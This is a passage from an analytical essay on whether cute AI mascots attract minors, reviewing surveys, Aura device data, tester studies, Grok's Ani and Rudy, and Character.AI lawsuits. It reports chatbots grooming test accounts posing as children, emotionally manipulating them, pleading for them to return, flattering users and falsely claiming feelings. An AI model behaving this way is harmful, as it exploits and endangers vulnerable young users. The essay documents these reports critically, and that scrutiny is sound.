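Meta's closest precedent is Horizon Worlds, a virtual world it opened to adults in the United States and Canada in December 2021. People entered it with a headset, appeared as cartoon figures, and spoke to each other aloud. Journalists and other visitors soon reported that it was full of children. In April 2023, Meta lowered the minimum age to 13 in both countries.

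The reports were convincing evidence that some minors had got in, but they were anecdotes, and Meta did not publish a count of under-age users. Visitors judged age by voice, and a 16-year-old is harder to identify that way than a 7-year-old. A few excited children can also make a room seem full of children when most of the people in it are silent adults. Even a careful tally of visits on which somebody heard a child would count visits rather than people, and would depend on which rooms the visitors chose and when they went.

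The cartoon figures are one of several possible reasons why children came to Horizon Worlds, and the others would have applied even if the figures had looked like realistic adults. Meta's Quest 2 headset was a popular Christmas present in 2021, and it ran many games that children liked. A child who already had the headset could try Horizon Worlds at no extra cost. Families also shared headsets, so a child could enter on a parent's account without lying.

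The cartoon style may still have affected children's share of users. When Mark Zuckerberg posted a picture of his cartoon figure in August 2022, people mocked it so widely that he promised better graphics. If the style put adults off, it would have raised children's share without attracting any children. But every user got the same kind of figure, so there was no plainer version to compare it with.

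The headset sold for $299, the same price Meta now charges for the Muse Charm. Children could still get the headset if their parents were willing to pay. Parents have much less reason to buy a child a device that books travel and takes notes in meetings than they had to buy a games machine, but some may do so if it looks like a toy.

### Differences between cigarettes and AI agents

Cigarettes are a special case because they contain nicotine. Perks and colleagues note that adolescents can show signs of dependence within days or weeks of starting to smoke occasionally, so an advertisement only has to keep them interested until they become dependent. An AI agent contains no nicotine, so a child who installs Muse because of Jolly and finds it dull can delete it the same day.

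The companies' motives also differ. About three-quarters of regular adult smokers had tried their first cigarette before they were 18, according to the CDC, so a tobacco company that attracted no minors would eventually have lost most of its market. AI companies can win customers at any age. They may still value habits formed early, but suspicion of Reynolds's motives does not automatically apply to Meta or OpenAI.

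In other respects, the risk is greater than it was with cigarettes. Cigarettes cost money and a shopkeeper could refuse to sell them, while Muse is free and a child can try to install it at home. Joe Camel was also only an advertisement, so smoking didn't give a teenager who liked him any more of him, whereas a teenager who likes Jolly can open the app and talk to it. Liking the character should therefore lead to use more readily than it did with cigarettes, if the child can get past the age gate.

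At a congressional hearing in 1994, Reynolds's chief executive, James Johnston, pointed out that Snoopy advertised life insurance and Garfield advertised hotels without anyone accusing the advertisers of selling to children, according to the Reporters Committee, a press-freedom group. He was right that a cartoon alone doesn't give a product child customers. But unlike life insurance, an AI product that can do homework appeals to many 12-year-olds.

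Brand-switching also matters more for AI than it did for cigarettes, where it was the weakest part of the case against Joe Camel. A teenage smoker who changes brands suffers no additional harm, but a 15-year-old who moves from an assistant that Meta offers to teenagers to an agent that will write sexual material could be harmed a good deal. A mascot might therefore harm minors by changing which AI product they use, even if it persuades none of them to take up AI.

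## Surveys of children's use of AI companions

Most American teenagers already use AI, so if a mascot can change which AI product minors use, it could affect many of them. Published estimates of how many American teenagers use AI for company range from 12% to 72%, mostly because the surveys asked different questions. None of the surveys covers Muse or Dots, which came out after the latest one was conducted.

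### The main surveys

The highest figure comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a report by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families. The nonprofit surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. The teenagers first read a definition of AI companions as "digital friends or characters" for conversations that feel personal, with Character.AI and Replika as examples. ChatGPT or Claude could also count if people used them as companions, but homework helpers and voice assistants that only answer questions did not.

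Pew Research Center (2025), a polling organisation that takes no policy positions, surveyed 1,458 Americans of the same ages in September and October 2025. It asked about chatbots in general, and 64% of teenagers said they used them, including 28% who did so daily. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same survey that 57% of teenagers had used chatbots to find information, 54% for help with schoolwork, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

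The newest American figures include younger children. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports on a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Of those who used any kind of AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, which is about 32% of all the children. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, published its latest research on children in May and summarized it in *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026). According to the technology news site DIGIT, 56% of British 8- to 17-year-olds said they used AI, and 11% had used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend".

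Researchers at several universities and RAND, an American research institute, have run two surveys on the use of AI for mental-health advice. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed another 1,009 people of the same ages in November 2025.

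The table sets the questions side by side. Quotation marks show the original wording, and every percentage is a share of everyone surveyed.

| Survey | Country and ages | Question | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | US, 13–17 | "How often do you interact with AI companions?" | Anything but never | 72% |
| Robb and Mann | US, 13–17 | The same | At least a few times a month | 52% |
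| Robb and Mann | US, 13–17 | "Which of the following describes how you use or view AI companions?" | Conversation practice, emotional support, role-play, friendship or romance | 33% |
| Pew Research Center | US, 13–17 | Whether they "ever use" a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai" | Yes | 64% |
| McClain and colleagues | US, 13–17 | Whether they had ever used chatbots to "get emotional support or advice" | Yes | 12% |
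| Common Sense Media | US, 9–17 | How often they used AI for "discussing your feelings or personal problems" | Anything but never | About 32% |
| Ofcom | UK, 8–17 | Whether they had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend" | Yes | 11% |
| McBain and colleagues, early 2025 | US, 12–21 | Whether they had sought "advice or help" from AI when sad, angry or nervous | Yes | 13.1% |
| McBain and colleagues, late 2025 | US, 12–21 | Whether they had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | Yes | 19.2% |

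The samples have weaknesses too. About a third of Robb and Mann's respondents came from an opt-in commercial panel. The other American surveys used randomly recruited panels, but they reached minors through adults in the household. In Pew's survey, 449 of the 2,067 eligible parents did not let the researchers contact their child. If those parents are also stricter about AI, the published figures are slightly too high. Teenagers may also hide use that embarrasses them, which would make the figures too low. In the second survey by McBain and colleagues, 63% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice had told nobody.

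### Why the figures differ

Taken literally, Robb and Mann's result contradicts Pew's. Robb and Mann found that 72% of teenagers use AI companions, while Pew found that 64% use chatbots. An AI companion is a kind of chatbot, so the first share can't be larger than the second. The gap is larger than sampling error alone would normally produce.

The wording may explain part of the difference. A teenager who tried Character.AI once and gave it up could truthfully tell Pew that they did not use chatbots, but would still count towards the 72%. Others may have ignored the definition. Michael Robb told Education Week (2025), and acknowledged in his report, that some teenagers might have confused companions with tools such as ChatGPT. In the same survey, 46% said they used or viewed AI companions as a tool or program, which suggests that he is right.

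The results were much closer when researchers asked about particular purposes. In Robb and Mann's survey, 12% of teenagers used AI companions for emotional or mental-health support, 9% as a friend and 8% for romantic or flirtatious conversations. In Pew's survey, 12% also said they had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. So the 72% and the 12% could easily describe the same population of teenagers.

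The Common Sense figure for 2026 fits less well with Pew's. Among those aged 13 to 17, nearly 40% had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, more than three times Pew's figure for emotional support. Use may have grown in the five months between the surveys, but probably not that much. "Personal problems" is a broad term, and a girl who asks how to word an apology to a friend may not regard the answer as emotional support. Common Sense also let children report rare use on a frequency scale, while Pew offered only yes or no. About 11% of all the children in the Common Sense survey discussed such things with AI at least weekly.

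Questions about opinions can also cause confusion because they don't measure use. According to the *Safer Internet Day 2026 Report* (2026), 41% of young people in Britain think AI can be a great source of emotional support, and 45% worry about people their age getting too close to it. A teenager can hold both opinions without ever having confided in a chatbot.

The smaller figures are therefore more relevant to concerns about attachment. Among teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey who had used AI companions, 80% spent more time with friends than with the AI, and 6% spent more time with the AI. These results don't support the statement by the organisation's chief executive, James Steyer, in the press release *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), that this is "a generation that's replacing human connection with machines". The press release also announced support for a law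 banning AI companions for minors, so Common Sense has a position to defend, although it published the less alarming results as well.

It also reported that about a third of teenagers found conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as those with friends. That figure is a share of all 1,060 respondents, including the 28% who had never used a companion and could only have been guessing.

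### Advice on mental health

The rise from 13.1% to 19.2% between the two surveys by McBain and colleagues suggests rapid growth, but the rate is uncertain. The later paper dates the first survey to 2024 and describes the rise as occurring over a year, while the original paper reports fieldwork in early 2025, about nine months before the second survey. The question in the second survey also added stress to the list of feelings, and the researchers drew the sample from only one of the two panels they had used for the first.

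The share of all young people surveyed who sought such advice at least monthly hardly changed, and works out at between 8% and 9% in both surveys. These regular users made up 65.5% of those who had sought such advice in the first survey and 42.8% in the second, so the apparent increase was all in occasional use.

Both headline figures also include adults aged 18 to 21, who were more likely than minors to ask AI for this kind of advice. Based on the published percentages, about 8% of 12- to 17-year-olds had done so in the first survey and about 16% in the second. These are rough estimates because the first survey included only 147 people aged 18 to 21. More than 90% of users in each survey found the advice at least somewhat helpful, but McBain and colleagues caution that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter.

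Use of AI for emotional support does not seem to peak in adolescence. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) gives a higher figure for young adults than the 12% that Pew found among teenagers a few months earlier. This counts against the claim that companionable AI appeals especially to minors. But McBain and colleagues note that older respondents may have better access to smartphones and less parental supervision, so minors could be just as interested but have fewer opportunities to use it.

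### Children under 13

The best figures on younger children come from the 2026 Common Sense survey. Among 9- to 12-year-olds, 81% had used some kind of AI, 58% had used a chatbot, and about 17% used AI daily. Of those who had used AI, 29% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, which is about 23% of all children that age.

| Age | Had used a chatbot | Used AI of any kind | AI users who had discussed feelings or problems with it |
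|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 | 58% | 81% | 29% |
| 13–15 | 71% | 89% | 39% |
| 16–17 | 77% | 92% | 48% |

Many of these younger children were probably below the minimum age for the chatbot they used. ChatGPT was by far the most popular AI tool in the survey, and OpenAI requires its users to be at least 13, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). ChatGPT has a plain logo and no face, so a product doesn't need a mascot for underage children to use it. Common Sense points out that people can use ChatGPT without signing up, so a child can use it without entering a false birthday.

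Adults may have approved some of this use. Of the 9- to 12-year-olds who used AI, 47% did so on a school device and 37% on a shared family device. Common Sense did not separate supervised from unsupervised use.

None of these surveys includes children under 8, so they can't show whether what preschoolers like in experiments affects what they use at home.

### Teenagers on an adults-only product

Pew's survey includes one well-known product for adults, Anthropic's assistant Claude. Anthropic requires users to be at least 18, according to Axios, but 5% of teenage chatbot users told Pew that they used Claude. That is about 3% of all teenagers, or roughly 600,000 people in the United States. The estimate is based on only about 45 respondents, some of whom may have used Claude through another company's product.

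Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reports that 59% of teenagers used ChatGPT, 23% Google's Gemini, 20% Meta AI, 14% Copilot and 9% Character.AI. Claude was much less famous than ChatGPT, so its low share doesn't show that its age limit kept teenagers out. A better test would compare Claude's share among teenagers with its share among adults. If teenagers used Claude much less than adults did, but used rival chatbots about as much, the age limit might be part of the reason.

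The list also shows that a product can be popular with teenagers without a cute character. ChatGPT had more than six times as many teenage users as Character.AI, the product on the list most obviously built around characters, though the two differ in many other ways.

The 72% figure does not show how many teenagers used adults-only companions. Robb and Mann note that some companion platforms say they are for adults, but did not ask teenagers which platforms they used. The figure therefore includes both permitted and prohibited use, in unknown proportions.

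### The reasons children give

Robb and Mann asked the 758 teenagers who had used AI companions why they did so, and let them choose up to three reasons. The most common were entertainment (30%), curiosity about the technology (28%), advice (18%), constant availability (17%) and not being judged (14%), while 12% said they could tell the AI things they would not tell friends or family. Between 6% and 9% chose each of the three least common reasons, which were that AI was easier than talking to real people, that it helped them practise social skills and that it made them feel less lonely.

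Boys were more likely than girls to say they used companions for entertainment (37% against 24%). In the 2026 Common Sense survey, 91% of AI users aged 9 to 12 used AI for entertainment, and 74% used it for schoolwork.

None of the published questions covers whether a character's face, voice or cuteness made a child try a product or keep using it. The closest items concern the AI's manner, such as the 14% who liked that it did not judge them. The answer "It's entertaining" could reflect an interest in characters, since 12% of all the teenagers used companions for role-play, but it could equally refer to other uses, such as having a chatbot write silly poems.

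Researchers could easily add a question about an app's looks, but if few children chose looks as a reason for using it, that would not prove that looks had no effect. People often don't know what influenced them, and a 15-year-old may not want to admit to downloading an app because its mascot was cute. A child may also give curiosity as the reason when the mascot made them curious.

In a 2026 Common Sense survey, 11% of children who used AI agreed that they sometimes felt it understood them better than most people did. Among those who had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, 25% agreed. One child wrote that "ChatGPT is my friend." But when all the children surveyed were asked whom they would go to first about feelings or personal problems, only 5% chose a chatbot, while 56% chose a trusted adult and 32% a friend.

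A fifth of AI users said it would be somewhat or very hard to go a month without AI. Common Sense counts this as a sign of dependency, but a child who relies on AI for algebra could give the same answer as one who would miss its company.

### A friendly chatbot inside Snapchat

Children don't always have to seek out a chatbot. *Me, myself & AI* (2025), by the British online-safety organisation Internet Matters, notes that generative AI has moved onto search engines, games and social media that children already use every day. Snapchat, a messaging app popular with teenagers, added a chatbot called My AI in February 2023 and made it free to all users that April. The chatbot appears alongside users' friends in the app, and users can customise its avatar.

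*Teens, Tech, and Talk* (Vanhoffelen, Vandenbosch and Schreurs, 2025) surveyed 303 pupils, with an average age of about 16, at five Belgian secondary schools in August and September 2023. It found that 69.8% had sent at least one message to My AI, Snapchat's chatbot. It also cites a British finding that 72% of adolescents who were online had used My AI by June 2023, two months after it became free. My AI probably spread so quickly mainly because it was in an app that teenagers already had, and a plain chatbot in the same place might have spread about as quickly.

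Vanhoffelen and colleagues then asked the pupils who had used My AI how often they felt certain emotions after chatting with it, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). Positive emotions such as enthusiasm and inspiration averaged 2.04, and negative ones such as distress and nervousness averaged 1.58. Most pupils therefore seem to have found My AI neither especially exciting nor upsetting.

Younger pupils responded more positively. With each additional year of age, the odds of having messaged My AI fell by about 28%, and the score for positive emotions fell by 0.13 points, a predicted difference of about half a point between a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. This fits the prediction that friendly characters appeal less as children grow up, but the researchers acknowledge that younger adolescents also tend to feel more positive in general.

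Robb and Mann found a similar pattern in trust, with 27% of 13- and 14-year-olds trusting information or advice from AI companions, compared with 20% of 15- to 17-year-olds. Yet older teenagers are more likely to discuss their feelings with AI. Younger adolescents may be more easily impressed by a chatbot, while older ones have more problems they would rather not discuss with their parents.

Every pupil had access to the same version of My AI, so the study can't isolate the effect of the avatar. The sample was also small, and it was unrepresentative because most of the pupils were girls and most considered their families well off. The study is better evidence that teenagers will try a friendly chatbot inside a familiar app than that the friendliness attracted them.

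### The heaviest users and loneliness

In Pew's survey, 21% of Black teenagers had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, compared with 13% of Hispanic and 8% of white teenagers. McBain and colleagues suggest that some Black young people may ask chatbots for mental-health advice more often because they have poorer access to professional help or feel that professionals don't meet their needs. Their own evidence on this is limited, because only 16 Black respondents in their second survey had asked for such advice.

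That survey did find that girls and young women had about twice the odds of boys and young men of having asked a chatbot for mental-health advice. A quarter of the girls and young women had done so. The odds were also nearly three times as high at ages 15 to 17 as at 12 to 14. People who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were more likely to have asked a chatbot too, so AI was not simply a substitute for medical care.

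In the 2026 Common Sense survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Common Sense warns that a single survey can't show whether AI makes children lonely, loneliness leads them to AI, or something else causes both.

A third factor could cause both loneliness and AI use. A child who moves to a new school, for example, may have few friends and a lot of schoolwork to catch up on, and so be lonely and use AI for homework without either causing the other. Age could also produce a link, because teenagers are more likely than younger children to use AI daily. If they are also lonelier, the two would be linked even if neither affected the other. The published percentages are not adjusted for age.

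The comparison also covers every kind of AI, including search summaries and homework tools, which have little to do with companionship. A more relevant result is that, among AI users, 45% of those who felt lonely at least some of the time had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, compared with 31% of those who rarely or never felt lonely. Vanhoffelen and colleagues also cite a study of Danish high-school students in which those who turned to chatbots for social support were lonelier than those who did not use chatbots. These results make it more plausible that lonely children look to AI for comfort, but the results would be the same if confiding in AI had led children to neglect their friends.

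Common Sense plans to recruit new children each time it repeats its survey, so the results can show whether loneliness and AI use rise together across the country, but not which came first for any child. To learn that, researchers would have to follow the same children over time. Vanhoffelen and colleagues mention one study that did so, in which adolescents with mental-health problems were more likely to use AI for company or escape, and this in turn increased their dependence on it. That order suggests that distress leads to AI use, but an earlier event, such as bullying, could still have caused both.

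Assigning children to chatbots at random would rule out such common causes. In the four-week trial on British adults, warm chatbots had no detectable effect on loneliness compared with cold ones, but no comparable trial on minors appears to exist. If loneliness does come first, some lonely children would seek out an AI to talk to, regardless of its appearance.

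## Usage records, test accounts and court cases

Surveys depend on what children remember and are willing to admit. Records of what people type and which apps they open avoid that problem, but they often lack users' ages and never contain users' reasons. Researchers and campaigners have also posed as children to see how chatbots respond, and families and governments have sued over harm to minors.

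### Conversations from people of unknown age

In August 2026, the medical journal JAMA Network Open published *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, in which McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection called WildChat. In their abstract, they describe the study as an evaluation of how often adolescents discuss mental health with chatbots. But their published method has no step for establishing anyone's age, so the results describe ChatGPT users in general and should not be quoted as figures for teenagers.

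The researchers used a language model to classify the conversations under two definitions of a mental health conversation. The narrow definition required a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, and 0.21% of conversations met it. The broad one included any conversation that touched on mental health, and 4.90% met it, 23 times as many. The result supports the researchers' view that differing definitions are a large part of the reason published estimates vary so much.

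Even the broad figure is uncertain. When the researchers checked the classifier against human judgement on 370 conversations, it wrongly flagged about 5% of those unrelated to mental health. If it had the same error rate across the whole collection, errors alone could produce a figure of about 4.90%. The figure also counts conversations rather than people, so someone who has 99 conversations with ChatGPT about homework and confides in it in one more has spent only 1% of their conversations on personal problems.

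### The source of the 42% figure

In December 2025, Axios' *AI companions* wrongly presented a figure from device records as something children had reported. It said children "reported using AI for companionship 42% of the time" and attributed related figures on violence to survey responses. The numbers came from Aura, an American company that sells software for monitoring children's devices. Aura (2025) labelled them "Aura device data" in its announcement. They were based on the AI use of more than 3,000 children aged 5 to 17, over 42,000 days of activity. Aura also commissioned a survey of 2,000 parents and their children, but used it for other topics, such as family arguments about screen time.

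It is less clear what the 42% is a percentage of. Aura wrote on its website, "When kids use AI, 42% of the time it's for companionship," which could refer to minutes, conversations or days. A later paper by researchers from Aura and the University of North Carolina, *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026), helps to settle this. Aura (2026) describes the paper as building on the December report. The researchers counted app-days, meaning everything one child typed into one AI app on one day. They had 42,355 app-days from 3,363 children, which closely matches the size of Aura's earlier dataset.

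The figures for violence also match. Aura reported that about 37% of companionship interactions involved violence, and 37% of 42% is 15.5%, close to the 15.3% of app-days in which Maheux and colleagues found violence. The 42% is therefore probably a share of app-days, not of children or of time. The paper has no category called companionship, so Aura must have combined several, probably including role-play, friendly chat and emotional support.

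### What the keystrokes contain

Aura collected this data through an optional keyboard that records what a child types on a phone or tablet. The records run from January to September 2025 and cover 88 AI apps. A language model sorted each app-day into themes, and an app-day could have several. The researchers checked the results against 360 records that people had sorted.

| Theme | Share of children | Share of app-days | App-days per child with that theme |
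|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI as a tool | 83% | 62% | 9 |
| Friendly chat | 25% | 6% | 3 |
| Violence | 21% | 15% | 9 |
| General role-play | 18% | 9% | 6 |
| Sexual role-play | 16% | 15% | 12 |
| Romantic role-play | 15% | 8% | 7 |
| Support with sadness or anxiety | 12% | 3% | 3 |

In these records, a quarter of the children had chatted with an AI as they might with a friend, on an average of three app-days each. Fewer children engaged in sexual role-play, but they averaged 12 app-days. These averages combine very different levels of use, since half of the children used AI apps on four days or fewer and one used them on 247. A fifth of the children had chats in the violence category, but it also includes fictional fights, so they did not necessarily threaten anyone.

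Aura promoted this data in December 2025 by calling AI "the new imaginary friend", and in July 2026 by announcing that children mainly use AI as a tool. Both can be true, because a child can ask for help with algebra and flirt with a character on the same day. But in July Aura also said that 62% of children use AI as a tool, which is actually the share of app-days. The share of children is 83%. Aura sells monitoring software, so it has an interest in parents being concerned about AI. It also employs several of the researchers, although the paper passed peer review.

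Younger children used AI for role-play relatively more than older teenagers did. Among those under 12, sexual role-play appeared in 11% to 19% of app-days, depending on age, and tool use in about half. At 16 and 17, tool use appeared in 80% of app-days, and sexual and romantic role-play in only 2% to 8%. This pattern fits the prediction that characters appeal most to younger children, but there are other explanations. Parents may install monitoring software on a young child's phone because they have already found something worrying, and a 17-year-old may know how to avoid it. The youngest groups were also small enough that a few heavy users could affect the percentages. Some of the recorded ages are clearly wrong, since eight users are listed as 1 year old.

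The keyboard captured only the child's side of each conversation, so the records don't show whether the child or the chatbot introduced the sexual content. Maheux and colleagues think the records understate explicit conversations, because children could switch the keyboard off.

Children also befriended AI that was not presented as a character. More than 450 children treated ChatGPT as a friend at some point, over half of all those who chatted with any AI in this way. ChatGPT had far more users than any companion app, so the number would be large even if only a small share of them befriended it.

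### Which apps children opened

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study using Aura's records, found that few children used dedicated companion apps. It examined the devices of 6,488 minors aged 4 to 17 between September 2024 and April 2025. About a third had used an AI app of any kind, including 9% of 8- and 9-year-olds, 20% of 10- to 12-year-olds and 50% of 15- to 17-year-olds. The median user spent about 11 seconds a day on AI apps, averaged over all recorded days, while the heaviest user spent nearly three hours.

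ChatGPT had 1,632 users in the sample. The most popular apps marketed for companionship were PolyBuzz, with 172, and Character.AI, with 128. The seven such apps with at least ten users each reached at most 423 children in total, or 6.5% of the sample. That is far below the 72% of teenagers who told Common Sense Media that they had used AI companions. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the records omit web browsers, voice conversations and chatbots inside other apps such as Snapchat, and the sample includes younger children. Still, the gap is too wide for the 72% to be a good guide to how many teenagers use apps like Character.AI.

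One app on the list, Pengu, has a cute character as its main attraction. Pengu, in which users raise virtual AI pets, had 58 users, as many as the companion app Talkie and almost as many as Google's Gemini (60). The researchers did not class it as a companion app, which shows that a count of companion apps can easily miss cute products. But children may have used Pengu because raising a pet is a game, rather than because of how the character looks.

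These counts also can't show what proportion of any app's users are minors, because Aura's sample contains no adults. If 2% of minors use Character.AI, they could make up a twentieth of its users or half, depending on how many adults use it. The companies have records of all their users, but the ages in those records are only as accurate as the companies' age checks. Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, questioned four AI companion companies in 2025 and found that none had robust checks (*Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*). If a company asked users for their age and published the results, its count of minors would therefore be a minimum.

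eSafety's own survey gives a rare estimate for adults-only products, with 2% of Australian 10- to 17-year-olds having used a companion app intended for people aged 18 or older. That would be about 50,000 children, but the survey result doesn't separate those who came for a character from those who came for sexual content, or out of curiosity.

### Adults posing as minors

Researchers can learn how a chatbot would treat a child by opening an account as a child. In April 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm Lab published assessments of Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companions. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) reports that testers easily got around age limits and drew the companions into sexual exchanges. The companions also claimed to be real and to have feelings, despite disclaimers. Common Sense rated the risk to minors "unacceptable" and recommended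 that nobody under 18 use such products. Its announcement doesn't give the number of accounts, hours or conversations, so readers can't tell how often testers met these problems.

ParentsTogether Action, a campaign group for parents, published fuller details of a similar test in *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025). Adult researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15 and opened a Character.AI account for each. The company then accepted users from the age of 13, so the researchers gave a false age when they opened the account for 12-year-old Olivia, but they told every chatbot she was 12. They chose ten characters to suit each child's interests and talked to the 50 characters for about 50 hours in total.

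The testers recorded 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. Of these, 296 involved grooming or sexual exploitation, 173 emotional manipulation, 98 violence or other dangerous behaviour, 58 risks to mental health, and 44 racism or hate speech. In one case, a character told a 13-year-old how to hide from her parents that she had stopped taking prescribed medication.

The researchers counted every harmful reply separately, so one long scene could add dozens to the total. They didn't publish the total number of replies, so readers can't calculate what proportion were harmful. After talking to each character for 15 minutes, they dropped the 24 that lacked ideas or curiosity and spent the rest of their time with the other 26. That choice is reasonable, since a child would probably abandon a dull character too, but it means the results describe the livelier ones. The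 researchers raised sensitive topics themselves in some conversations. They had no adult accounts for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbots treated children differently from adults.

The transcripts are still alarming, because even one is enough to prove that a child could have come across such content. But they can't show how many children do, because adults following a plan wrote the child's side. A real child might have left after a minute or stayed for hours. Aura's records show that some real children do have sexual conversations with AI, but not whether those conversations resembled the ones in the test.

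In the test, all the grooming came from characters presented as adults, such as teachers and celebrities. Cuddly characters could be harmful too. An imitation of Eeyore, the gloomy donkey from Winnie-the-Pooh, convinced a 13-year-old girl that the only two guests at her birthday party had come to mock her. The researchers chose characters they expected each child to like, so the test can't show that real children would have chosen Eeyore.

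When the researchers took breaks, many characters sent messages asking them to come back, and all the researchers felt some compulsion to carry on for longer than they had intended. They were adults doing a job, which suggests that this tactic also works on adults. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, describe similar tactics. They interviewed 16 people who had romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25, most of whom also shared parts of their conversations. The companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care. A company whose chatbot pleads with a 14-year-old may therefore be using the same design on everyone, without having aimed it at minors.

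HealthDay's *Companion chatbots have fewer safeguards for teens than general assistant chatbots* summarises a peer-reviewed study in which Ryan Brewster and colleagues posed as teenagers in crisis in 75 conversations with 25 chatbots, 15 of them companions. The researchers rated 63% of the responses favourably for empathy but only 47% for appropriateness. All ten general assistants had self-harm policies, compared with seven of the 15 companions. A chatbot can sound caring while giving a teenager poor advice, and a relational style may make that advice more persuasive.

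### Ani and Rudy

In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added two animated companions to its Grok chatbot app. One was Ani, a flirtatious young woman in the style of Japanese cartoons. The other was Rudy, a red panda in a hoodie and shorts who told "cute bedtime stories", according to Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok’s new companion feature*. Users could switch Rudy to a "bad" mode, in which he swore at and insulted them.

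xAI's own instructions show that Ani's behaviour was intended. As quoted in MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns*, they describe the character as "codependent" and direct it to "be explicit and initiate". In his bad mode, Rudy referred to school bombings and violence against children. The technology journalist Casey Newton found Ani willing to describe sex, which 9to5Mac contrasted with the app's rating in Apple's App Store, where it was open to children aged 12 and over.

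The launch put a cute character and a sexual one in the same app, behind the same weak age gate. Anyone who opened the app for Rudy's bedtime stories would have found Ani beside him, so a cute character could lead a child to adult material without producing any itself. Rudy's two modes also show that a character's looks can reveal little about what it will say, since a parent who glanced at the screen would have seen a panda in a hoodie in either mode.

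Ani and Rudy shared an app, a publisher and a launch, so figures on how many minors chose each character would be valuable, but none appear to be public. Even those figures would not show the effect of cuteness alone, because the characters also differed in sex, voice, stories and attitude. If teenage boys chose Ani over Rudy, a panda, for example, that would not prove that pandas don't appeal to minors.

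xAI's terms allow 13- to 17-year-olds to use Grok with a parent's permission, according to the parents' guide Protect Young Eyes. The company therefore can't answer criticism of Ani by citing a rule that excludes adolescents, as Meta can with Muse.

Little has changed since the launch. By January 2026, the app was rated 13+ in Apple's store and Teen in Google's, according to Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* (2026). Apple had replaced its 12+ category with 13+ for all apps, so the new label doesn't show that xAI had become stricter. Common Sense Media tested Grok, including its Kids Mode, with accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds and again rated the risk unacceptable. Its *Grok by xAI* reported that the companions still engaged in erotic role-play and that the app used notifications and gambling-like rewards to bring users back. Protect Young Eyes' guide, online in July 2026,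 lists Ani among the companions still available and describes entering a birthdate as the only age check.

### Lawsuits as case reports

A lawsuit over harm to a child resembles a case report in medicine, a detailed account of what happened to one patient. It can reveal a danger that surveys missed, but it has no comparison group, and the plaintiff chooses what to include. The plaintiff's allegations, the contents of the documents and the court's findings can differ greatly.

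In the best-known case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She filed the suit in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, and also sued Google and the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Garcia alleged that the company had few if any ways of protecting her son or alerting an adult. She also alleged that its chatbot misleadingly presented itself as a friend, a romantic partner and a psychotherapist, according to *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026). The chatbot imitated Daenerys Targaryen, an adult character from *Game of Thrones*, so the case concerned how the chatbot related to Setzer and had little to do with cuteness.

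Character.AI defended itself partly on free-speech grounds. IBTimes UK's *Google and AI Firm Settle Contentious Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that the court rejected that defence to some of the claims and allowed the case to continue. In that ruling, the court did not decide whether Garcia's account was true.

On January 7, 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. The judge dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants also settled four other cases. So no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death. JURIST notes that he had been struggling with his mental health, which would have made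 it hard to separate the chatbot's effect from other causes. The settlement is not evidence for either side, because companies settle both strong and weak cases.

The day after the settlement, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its founders in state court. This case is closer to the dispute over mascots, because Kentucky alleges that the characters "were designed to entice children" and put engagement before children's wellbeing. It cites as evidence chatbots based on characters from the young children's programmes Paw Patrol, Bluey and Sesame Street.

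Those examples are much better evidence of appeal to children than Jolly's rosy cheeks, because the characters already had an audience of preschoolers. They are weaker evidence of the company's intent, because the state acknowledges that users created some of the characters. If a user made the Bluey chatbot, its presence shows only that the company tolerated it. Disney had demanded in 2025 that Character.AI remove Disney's characters, alleging that some of the chatbots were sexually exploitative, and the company said it had done so.

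The state also quotes Shazeer, who said in a 2023 interview that he wanted to build the product and "launch as fast as we can". In another interview, he compared the work to alchemy and said the fun part was letting people use it however they wanted. These remarks support the allegation that the founders were in a hurry. But Shazeer didn't mention children in them, whereas the 1975 Reynolds memo named 14- to 24-year-olds as the market for cigarettes.

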